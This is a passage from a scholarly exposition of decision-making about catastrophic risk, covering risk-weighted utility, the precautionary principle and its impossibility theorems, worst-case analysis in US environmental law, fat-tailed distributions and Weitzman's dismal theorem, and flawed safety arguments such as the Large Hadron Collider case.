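Two citizens can agree on every probability and payoff in the regulator's table and still reasonably disagree over Allow or Restrict, but the government must choose for both. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposed that anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late. Buchak admits not knowing why caution should be the default, and relies on the fact that people ordinarily treat it as one.

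In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5 percent chance of disaster (−10,000) and a payoff of 500 otherwise. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent but reduces the payoff without disaster to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100 for limits. With *k* at 2.5, limits rank higher, at −248 compared with −764. Nobody can ask future people about their attitude to risk, so Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very risk-avoidant.

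Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds this default too strict. It would forbid a risk even if the chance that the person would object were only one in a million. A government can also be justified in building nuclear power stations that some reasonable people are cautious enough to reject. But Pettigrew agrees that cautious people should count for more. If three of eight climbers roped together would rather turn back than risk serious injury, their leader should turn the group back. Pettigrew therefore suggests averaging everyone's risk functions, with extra weight for the more cautious ones.

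In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) objects that applying an averaged risk attitude to total welfare can disregard what everybody wants. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both have Allais's preferences. One policy gives Afryea lottery B and Beom-seok lottery C, while another gives them A and D. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket is drawn, both policies pay the same two prizes, though sometimes to different people, so total welfare is the same and the policies rank equally under the averaged attitude. Pettigrew replies that a government has to justify its risk function to the people affected, not each choice it makes with that function. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy two people whose shared preference the government had ignored. He thinks that choosing for others by one's own risk attitude shares a core wrong of paternalism,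 because it replaces their judgment about their own good.

### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew's main target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it go well. Longtermists often argue that reducing the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Pettigrew tests this in a model with four futures:

| Future | Utility | Probability |
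|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes all three of the other futures proportionally more likely. Since the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, expected utility strongly favors prevention. But when *k* is 1.5, the happy future's weight shrinks to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's grows to 15 in 100 million. Prevention then does more harm than good, and hastening extinction scores higher than doing nothing. An exponent of 1.5 is only moderately cautious, and is lower than the exponent of 2 that led the regulator to choose Restrict.

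The result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. At this level of caution, preventing extinction would again be the better choice if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, or if the miserable future were one tenth as likely. These changes would have to be larger for more cautious people to favor prevention.

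Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject longtermist assumptions about value or morality, but takes no position. One could equally take it as a reason to reject risk avoidance in such choices. Mogensen questions whether respect for other people's attitudes can support the argument. Someone who exists in only some possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so the gamble has no risk-weighted value for that person. This objection is weaker when a regulation mainly affects people already alive.

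### Caution when the probability is agreed

Risk avoidance can still justify caution when the probability of catastrophe is known. If a developer proves that the chance is exactly 0.4 percent, the regulator can no longer argue for Restrict on the ground that the probability is missing, but can still argue for it on the ground of risk avoidance. The regulator must then defend the risk function, and no calculation can show that *p*² is right and *p* is wrong. Evidence about how cautious citizens are can help, though citizens may disagree with one another.

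The theory still needs probabilities as inputs, and Buchak leaves open how groups should proceed when these are imprecise or disputed. A shared attitude to risk can sometimes make the dispute irrelevant. The committee members who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and 20 percent disagreed under expected utility, with one favoring Allow and the other Restrict. If both accept *r*(*p*) = *p*² and split the remaining probability evenly between the other two states, Restrict is the best act at every probability of catastrophe up to about 28 percent, so they can agree on it without settling whose estimate is right.

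## The precautionary principle as a decision rule

Governments that want to justify caution under scientific uncertainty usually cite the precautionary principle and seldom cite maximin or a risk function. The principle has appeared in international environmental agreements since the 1980s. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) distinguishes three uses of it. As a decision rule, it selects one policy from several. As a procedural requirement, it limits how officials may reach a decision. As a rule about evidence, it guides what people should believe. A regulator has to choose an act and therefore needs a decision rule, which many official wordings of the principle don't supply.

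### What the official wordings require

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle: a harm, a level of evidence that an activity might cause it, and a remedy. The best-known wordings specify these parts differently.

| | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
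| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | "Precautionary measures" |
| EU treaty, Article 191 | Not stated | Not stated | Environmental policy based on the principle |

The Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, only forbids using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing precautions. A regulator who chose Allow because safeguards were too expensive would still comply with it. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) suggests that the declaration was aimed at skeptics who wanted to postpone limits on greenhouse gases until all the evidence was in. Critics call such versions of the principle trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But people do demand it in political arguments, and the declaration gives their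 opponents an answer.

The Wingspread Statement, from a conference of the Science and Environmental Health Network, requires precautionary measures but does not specify who must take them or pay for them. It also aims to protect both health and the environment without ranking them, though the two can conflict, as they would if a genetically modified crop fed hungry people but damaged the surrounding land. Turner and Hartzell point out that "precautionary measures" could mean abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, or preparing to repair it afterwards. In the regulator's table, Ban means abstaining and Restrict makes the harm smaller, so either would satisfy the statement and only Allow would violate it.

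The EU treaty gives the principle legal force but doesn't define it. In 2000, the European Commission published a procedure for applying the principle, but it didn't define it in detail either. An official therefore can't choose between Restrict and Ban from the treaty alone.

### When the remedy is dangerous too

Any version of the precautionary principle that requires action must specify how much evidence triggers that requirement. Manson examined the lowest possible threshold, at which people must adopt the remedy if an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe. He called this the catastrophe principle and objected that the remedy might lead to catastrophe too. A banned technology could have been the only means of stopping some future pandemic, so the principle would rule out Ban as well as Allow.

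Turner and Hartzell compare this to an old objection to Pascal's wager. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to avoid punishment.

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) grants that "better safe than sorry" seems sensible in ordinary life but argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent, because regulation always creates risks of its own and so these forms forbid the steps they require. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein concludes that the principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

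One reply is to require a minimum of evidence, which would exclude the imaginary pandemic. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that the contradiction returns whenever evidence for the remedy's dangers also meets the minimum. Surgeons give patients antibiotics to prevent infection, for example, but heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, and there is evidence for both dangers. Some defenders say that only infection counts in the context of an operation, but Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm. Turner and Hartzell also note that raising the minimum makes the principle cover fewer uncertain cases, which are the ones people wanted it for.

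Another reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good, so the harms of a dangerous technology count for more than the benefits lost by banning it. Steel objects that regulating is itself an action. If a ban hurts people, the government has caused that harm, and the duty not to cause harm counts against the ban.

### Proportionality

Steel's own solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

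Suppose the regulator adopts this version of the principle: if some scientific evidence suggests that an act could cause a loss of 500 or more, replace it with an act that could not. This rules out Allow, which could lose 1000. Restrict could lose only 60 and Ban nothing, so both are consistent with this version. If the technology is benign, Restrict gives up 20 and Ban gives up 100, so Restrict is the more efficient choice. If some evidence also supports the pessimistic engineers' view that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 900 despite the safeguards, the same version rules out Restrict and leaves Ban.

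If there is some evidence that a ban could cause an equally large loss, perhaps by leaving the country without a vaccine, this version forbids all three acts. Steel lets the regulator adjust the version to the case. If the evidence is strong against the technology but weak against the ban, a version that requires strong evidence can consistently recommend the ban.

Steel limits these adjustments to the precautionary principle with a more basic requirement that officials not use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious environmental threat. A regulator therefore can't keep raising the standard of evidence until nothing meets it. But if equally strong evidence points to equally large disasters under every act, no version of the principle can recommend any act. Steel accepts such results, so if no version could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, for example, the principle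 could not justify that war.

Proportionality therefore removes the contradiction but leaves some choices undecided. It also requires the regulator to compare the strength of the evidence on each side, which is close to comparing probabilities. Buchak lists three main criticisms of strong versions of the principle: they are vague, they lack justification, and they neglect the risks that every policy carries. An obvious answer to the last is to compare the risks directly. If allowing the technology carries a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe and banning it carries a 0.5 percent chance of an equally bad one, the regulator could choose the ban as the safer act. This comparison never forbids every option, but it leaves out every consequence other than catastrophe.

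### Peterson's impossibility theorems

The philosopher Martin Peterson showed the problem with ranking acts this way. Suppose the regulator must choose between two research programs, Cautious and Bold, that could lead to the same three outcomes.

| Outcome | Utility | Chance under Cautious | Chance under Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −1000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Modest gain | 50 | 98% | 1% |
| Enormous gain | 1000 | 1% | 97.5% |

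The expected utility of Cautious is 49, and that of Bold is 960.5. A strict precautionary rule selects Cautious because it is less likely to lead to catastrophe. The rule would still select Cautious if the enormous gain were a million times larger.

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, used a weaker rule that he thought every defender of the principle should accept. It applies only when the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one act is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to cause a catastrophe. Peterson left "sufficiently" vague, but if a difference of half a percentage point is enough, the weaker rule also selects Cautious.

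Most people also think that some gain can make up for some added chance of catastrophe. In the example, someone who maximizes expected utility would accept Bold's extra half a percentage point of risk if Bold also raised the chance of the enormous gain by only about 0.6 points. Peterson's Archimedean condition requires that such trades can balance exactly. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble that has a 25 percent chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 restores it.

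Peterson proved that no complete, transitive ranking of acts can jointly satisfy the precautionary rule, the Archimedean condition and the requirement that an act never rank below another that does no better in any state. He concluded that the principle can't serve as a decision rule, though it might still guide beliefs or the way people set up decisions.

Another of Peterson's theorems concerns a rule that also treats acts as equally good if they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe. In Stewart's simplified version, one act has a 2 percent chance of destroying a city and a 1 percent chance of destroying a country, while another has a 1 percent chance of destroying the city and a 2 percent chance of destroying the country. Both have a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, so the rule permits either, but the first act is plainly better because it is less likely to destroy the country. A defender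 of the principle can avoid this result more easily, by using the size of the catastrophe to break ties.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects three of the assumptions. One is that the regulator can list the possible outcomes. Some writers think the precautionary principle matters most when nobody can list them, as with the chemicals that turned out to damage the ozone layer. Peterson's theorem doesn't cover those cases, but neither do the rules that compare acts by their outcomes, so this objection limits the theorem without supplying an alternative.

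Another objection is that Peterson's rule is based only on the most likely catastrophe under each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leak at a nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. Suppose one method kills the repair team in one situation, which has a 10 percent chance of occurring, and the other kills them in six situations, each with a chance of about 4 percent. Peterson's rule selects the second method because 4 is less than 10, even though that method's total risk of killing the team is about 24 percent.

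In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) replies that the six situations should count as one because each method has the same result in all of them. The rule then gives the right answer. Stefánsson concedes that examples with several different catastrophes could still cause trouble, and would apply the rule only where a single catastrophe is at stake. This concession is enough for the argument against the rule, because a general principle that gives unacceptable advice in simple cases is itself unacceptable.

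Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to Peterson's Archimedean condition, which assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for catastrophes. The principle's supporters single out catastrophes because they think ordinary benefits can't make up for them, so a contradiction is unsurprising. Boyer-Kassem also doubts that all values share a common scale, since it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

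Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that each of Boyer-Kassem's objections can be answered. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, maintained all of them.

### Weaker assumptions

Steel had raised a different problem with the Archimedean condition. If people can only sort outcomes into groups such as "good" and "catastrophic", and evidence into "some" and "strong", they cannot tell when a gain exactly balances a risk. Stefánsson avoids this problem by requiring only that some gain can *at least* make up for some added chance of catastrophe.

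This weaker condition still leads to a contradiction. Suppose the regulator adds a program called Middle, with a 1.25 percent chance of catastrophe. Middle's gains are large enough to make it at least as good as Cautious, and Bold's gains are large enough to make Bold at least as good as Middle. Each step adds a quarter of a percentage point of risk, so a precautionary rule triggered by a half-point increase doesn't apply to either step. If preferences are transitive, Bold must be at least as good as Cautious. But Bold is half a point riskier than Cautious, so the rule ranks Cautious above Bold.

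A defender could instead set a fixed limit and reject any act whose chance of catastrophe exceeds it when a safer act is available. A limit of 1.2 percent permits Cautious and rejects Middle and Bold. This rule is compatible with transitivity, but Stefánsson shows that it can conflict with judging a policy part by part. Suppose a farming ministry considers three pesticides, each with large benefits and an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each one is below the limit and worth approving on its own. Together they have about a 1.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is above the limit, so the ministry must not approve all three, even if the chemicals don't interact.

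Stefánsson thinks this makes the limit impractical, because the ministry would have to consider every chemical it might ever approve at once. This difficulty may be tolerable, because a government that caps total pollution also refuses some factories it would have approved had they applied earlier. Stefánsson grants that consistency may not require judging part by part in the way it requires transitivity.

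Stefánsson also answers the objection about incomparable values. Two goods can lack an exact exchange rate and still allow some clear comparisons. People may be unable to rank a life with a little more freedom against one with a little more pleasure, but a life with 10 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom could be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom.

Stewart does without a ranking altogether. His version assumes only that the regulator can say which options are acceptable in a given choice. Some values may be incomparable, and the regulator may be unable to tell which of two events is more likely. The precautionary rule then makes an act unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to catastrophe. The trade-off condition requires only one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, in which the riskier act is still acceptable, so anyone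 who would accept Bold meets it.

| Result | Precautionary rule | Trade-off condition | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson | Prefer the act that is sufficiently less likely to cause catastrophe | Some gain exactly offsets some added chance | A complete and transitive ranking that respects better outcomes in every state |
| Stefánsson, difference | Same as Peterson's | Some gain at least offsets some added chance | Transitivity; the chance can rise by a sufficient amount |
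| Stefánsson, limit | Prefer an act within the limit to one above it | As in the row above, unless the chance is already exactly at the limit | Part-by-part judgment; the chance can rise past the limit |
| Stewart | Reject the act that is sufficiently more likely to cause catastrophe | At least one such act is acceptable | No complete ranking of values or likelihoods |

Stewart's proof takes a few lines because his two conditions directly contradict each other, a point on which he and Boyer-Kassem agree. Allowing for incomparable values therefore doesn't save the strict rule, but the theorem doesn't reveal a hidden flaw in it either. Defenders must either grant that some gain could make Bold acceptable, and so give up the rule in this form, or turn down the end of all disease to avoid half a percentage point of risk.

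Few defenders of the precautionary principle would reject every benefit that comes with a higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, even if they know that it may make a catastrophe more likely. Their support shows how unusual it would be to reject all such trades, although it doesn't prove that this one is good.

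### Trade-offs first, then security

Stewart suspects that the conflict arises because people apply trade-offs and precaution at the same time, and he proposes applying them in order. The regulator first keeps only the E-admissible acts, those with the highest expected utility under at least one prior. It then uses Gamma-maximin to compare the remaining acts by their security, the lowest expected utility each could have.

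For the committee whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe ran from 0.1 to 20 percent, the first stage of the two-stage rule eliminates Ban and leaves Allow and Restrict. The rule then selects Restrict because it is the more secure of the two.

The first stage of the two-stage rule prevents some excessive precaution. Used alone, gamma-maximin selects declining both of Elga's bets on a coin. But declining both does not maximize expected utility under any prior, so it is not E-admissible and the two-stage rule excludes it.

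The philosopher Paul Bartha and his coauthors reverse Stewart's order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximizing expected utility. Suppose the committee narrows its range to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. Allow now has the highest expected utility across the whole range, so Stewart's rule selects it regardless of security. If a loss of 1000 counts as a catastrophe and a loss of 60 does not, Bartha's order excludes Allow and selects Restrict. Stewart expects his own order to appeal to people who favor expected utility and Bartha's to appeal to committed supporters of precaution. Others may reject both, because a very large improvement in either security or expected utility seems worth a small sacrifice in the other.

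Stewart's rule also depends heavily on which priors the regulator admits. If one member thinks a catastrophe is 60 percent likely, Ban becomes E-admissible and the rule selects it for its security. If everyone agrees on a single probability, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility, so it adds no caution and would select Bold over Cautious.

### Disclosing the worst case

American environmental law once required officials to study the worst case without requiring them to base their decisions on it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before they take major actions. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the law's regulations, added a rule for missing information. If an agency wanted to proceed without important information that was unavailable or too expensive to obtain, it had to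 describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was.

McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, discusses *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, the first appeals court decision to interpret the worst case analysis rule. The case concerned a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, where a tanker might lose its entire cargo of oil. McChesney thought it unclear which projects the rule covered and how broad the analysis had to be. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the rule as simple and said it applied only in "rare but important circumstances".

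The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) proposed withdrawing its rule requiring worst-case analysis and complained that courts were using it to demand more than a reasonable analysis. Commenters had pointed out that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. The risk researcher Paul Slovic wrote that nobody knew how to do a worst-case analysis. Agencies were also spending time and money on studies their decision-makers did not find useful.

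The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced the rule, effective May 27 of that year. Agencies now had to summarize the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible evidence behind it and was not "pure conjecture". *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, a law review note, welcomed the change and described the new standard as a qualitative probability threshold. In Manson's terms, the council kept the specified harm but required a higher level of evidence.

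A federal appeals court nevertheless ordered the Forest Service to carry out a worst-case analysis of how a proposed ski resort in Washington State would affect a herd of mule deer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that the old rule may have been a permissible way to apply the law, but that the law itself had never required a worst-case analysis. It also held that courts should defer to the new rule because the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for the change.

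The ruling came on May 1, 1989. As *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* recalls, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska less than six weeks earlier, overwhelming the clean-up effort. The accident shows the value of studying such cases in advance. It is weaker evidence for the old rule in particular, because the new rule also covered unlikely disasters if credible evidence supported them.

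Neither rule required an agency to choose a particular project. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the law prohibits "uninformed" action by agencies, not "unwise" action. The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd, as long as it had first examined and published the consequences.

A regulator under the 1978 rule would similarly have had to publish the possible loss of 1000 under Allow and say how likely it seemed, but could then have chosen Allow. Disclosure doesn't lead to paralysis, because the regulator can describe the worst case of every act, including a ban. Disclosure also avoids Peterson's theorems, which apply only to rules for choosing, and it lets outsiders challenge figures such as the claim that safeguards would limit the loss to 60. The regulator still needs a minimum standard of evidence, since otherwise critics could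 always demand an even worse case.

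## Very small probabilities of very large losses

An agency that describes a worst case still has to decide how much weight to give it if it is very unlikely. The usual method is to multiply the loss by its probability, but this becomes unreliable when the loss could be far larger than any on record and its probability is too small to check.

### How fast extremes thin out

Human height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. American men average 5 feet 9 inches, 95 percent of them are between 5 feet 3 and 6 feet 3, and nobody on record has reached 9 feet. Share prices behave differently, as Phillips-Robins points out in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (2022). Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, was 50.3 percent. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread,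 the largest rise would have been about 16 percent.

Changes in share prices have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme changes falls only slowly as their size increases. The standard fat-tailed distribution is the power law, in which doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by the same number. In the table below, that number is four, and both distributions start from the same probability.

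| Size of event | Normal distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| More than 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 176 |
| More than 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 703 |

The regulator's table gives a single figure, −1000, for a catastrophe under Allow. Suppose instead that half of all catastrophes would cause a loss of 1000, a quarter 2000, an eighth 4000, and so on without end, while safeguards would still limit the loss to 60. If catastrophe has a 1 percent chance and the troublesome state 10 percent, each size of loss lowers Allow's expected utility by 5 points.

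| Largest loss counted | Its probability | Allow | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.5% | **88** | 75.6 |
| 2000 | 0.25% | **83** | 75.6 |
| 4000 | 0.125% | **78** | 75.6 |
| 8000 | 0.0625% | 73 | **75.6** |

Allow's expected utility keeps falling as the regulator includes larger losses, because each doubling of the loss only halves its probability. If each doubling made the loss four times rarer, the total deduction would never exceed 15, and Allow would still have the higher expected utility however many larger losses the regulator included. Expected utility converges only if probabilities shrink faster than losses grow.

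### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that forecasts of catastrophe tend to have fat tails even when the process behind them doesn't. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered how much people will be able to consume in about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the growth of consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a normal distribution whose variance nobody knows. The variance measures how widely the outcomes spread.
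2. Researchers must estimate the variance from a limited number of observations, which can never rule out a very large one. Averaging over all the possible variances turns the normal distribution into another, called Student's *t*, whose tails follow a power law.
3. The utility functions that economists commonly use have diminishing marginal utility. In Weitzman's main example, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.
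4. Each step down the logarithmic scale divides consumption by about 2.7, and so makes an extra unit worth 7.4 times as much. Far enough down, the probability falls more slowly than that, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite.

To illustrate step 4, suppose one standard deviation equals one step. From ten to eleven steps below the average, the probability under a normal distribution falls by a factor of about 36,000, which easily outweighs the factor of 7.4. Under a *t* distribution based on ten observations, it falls by a factor of only 2.6, which does not. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number it remains thicker than a normal tail.

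Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Strictly, it concerns the value of an extra unit of future consumption, but with these utility functions the expected loss is infinite too. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today to reduce the danger. Weitzman thought it might apply to climate change. From 22 published studies, he derived a chance of roughly 5 percent of more than 10°C of eventual warming and roughly 1 percent of more than 20°C, which he called crude guesses.

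He removed the infinity, which he didn't take literally, by setting a floor under consumption, based on what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its destruction. The answer depends heavily on that willingness to pay. In his model, a society that would give up 9 percent of its consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of destruction would give up 83 percent to remove a 1-in-200 chance. A society that would give up only 1 percent in the first case would give up 33 percent in the second.

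### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover most uncertain situations. The theorem holds only if the distribution has a sufficiently fat tail and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows how strange the second condition is, using the example of an asteroid that might hit Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. With such a utility function, society should pay even if the probability of a collision were 1 divided by a number with a million zeros.

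Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't take policies into account. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected loss would have no bearing on what to do. He argues that data on ancient climates put a high but secure upper limit on warming, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. The argument from consumption is weaker than the one from climate data, because economic history includes no case of 10°C of warming.

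*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) answered the earlier of Nordhaus's papers. Weitzman wrote that removing the infinity is easy, but the result depends on obscure details of how the economist removes it. The 33 and 83 percent figures illustrate this. He also argued that a policymaker who finds a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed model equally credible should not give equal weight to the policies they imply. If one expert tells a homeowner to buy fire insurance and an equally credible one says not to bother, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because being uninsured in a fire is much worse than wasting a premium.

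They also disagreed about whether people could wait and change course if warming looked disastrous. Weitzman doubted it, because about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after a century, and about 20 percent after a thousand years.

Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't show that society should spend almost everything on the climate, and Weitzman admitted that he couldn't say how much more it should spend. But the objections don't refute Weitzman's more modest claim that an analyst who leaves out the extremes is making an assumption that may determine the answer, and has to defend it.

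### Farber's compromise

In *Uncertainty* (2012), the legal scholar Daniel Farber proposes cutting off the tail of the distribution at a plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to compensate. He calls this the α-precautionary principle. It resembles Hurwicz's rule, with α as the weight on the worst case, but can compare the predictions of whole models as well as single outcomes.

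For climate change, Farber supposes that doing nothing would cost $1,000 trillion in the worst case and bring a $1 trillion benefit in the best. Even an optimist who gives the worst case a weight (α) of only 0.01 would calculate a cost of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion, which would justify a large investment in prevention. Nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles, could bring very large benefits as well as serious harm. Farber would therefore let research continue but restrict uses that expose the public until more is known about the risks.

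The rule is easy to apply, but the result depends mostly on the choice of worst case. Farber based his on an estimate that the world's future consumption is worth about $10¹⁶ today. That is $10,000 trillion, not the $1,000 trillion he used, and correcting the error raises the cost of inaction from $9 trillion to $99 trillion. The value of α is also open to dispute. Farber suggests that the White House's Office of Management and Budget could set standard values. This would make agencies consistent, but it wouldn't show that the values were right. He calls his conclusions preliminary.

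### Repeated exposure to ruin

Averages can also mislead when a loss leaves nothing to recover with. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that has a 99 percent chance of increasing the stake by half and a 1 percent chance of losing it all. After 500 rounds, 99.3 percent of such gamblers will have nothing, but the average return is still 48.5 percent a round because the few who remain are extremely rich.

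Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. A 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin may seem acceptable once, but a society that takes 10,000 such risks has a 63 percent chance of ruin, and the chance approaches certainty as it takes more. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite and conclude that no benefit can outweigh it. They apply this rule only to fat-tailed harms that could spread through a whole system. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear accidents, which do mostly local damage, but severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants.

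Ruin becomes nearly certain only if the risks that follow are of similar size. If the first risk is 1 percent and each later one is half the one before, the total stays below 2 percent however long the series lasts. The argument is therefore a better case for limiting the total risk a society takes over time than for refusing every risk. Treating ruin as an infinite loss also gives partial progress no value, because cutting the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would still leave the expected loss infinite.

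The example of genetically modified crops is also disputed. Weitzman thought they were much less likely to cause a disaster than climate change, because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations and few artificial ones are likely to outcompete the survivors. Taleb and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that natural changes start locally, where harmful ones die out, while farmers plant a modified crop across whole continents at once. This disagreement is about biology and can't be resolved with the mathematics of ruin.

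### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

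The first term covers the case in which the report is right, and the second covers the case in which it is wrong. If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

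Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three lines of defense:

- Any black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like these, and Earth has survived.
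- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either consume Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Their paper gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of a long argument in physics. Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people alive, a society willing to tolerate 1,000 expected deaths could accept the collider only if the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 6.5 million. If 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no good argument for a figure that low, so they concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

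An earlier American accelerator had run for five years on a flawed safety case. Its analysts had treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. But when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the original one, at 1 in a trillion a year instead of 2 in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument is therefore not evidence of danger. The formula's weak point is that hardly anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. Using independent arguments helps. If two each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Arguments that rely on the same physics give less protection.

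Under the formula, a developer's very low estimate of the risk can have almost no effect on the regulator's decision. Suppose the developer's study puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the study is wrong, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about 1 percent, which favors Allow. If both figures are 20 percent, the overall probability is about 4 percent, which favors Restrict.

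### Igniting the atmosphere

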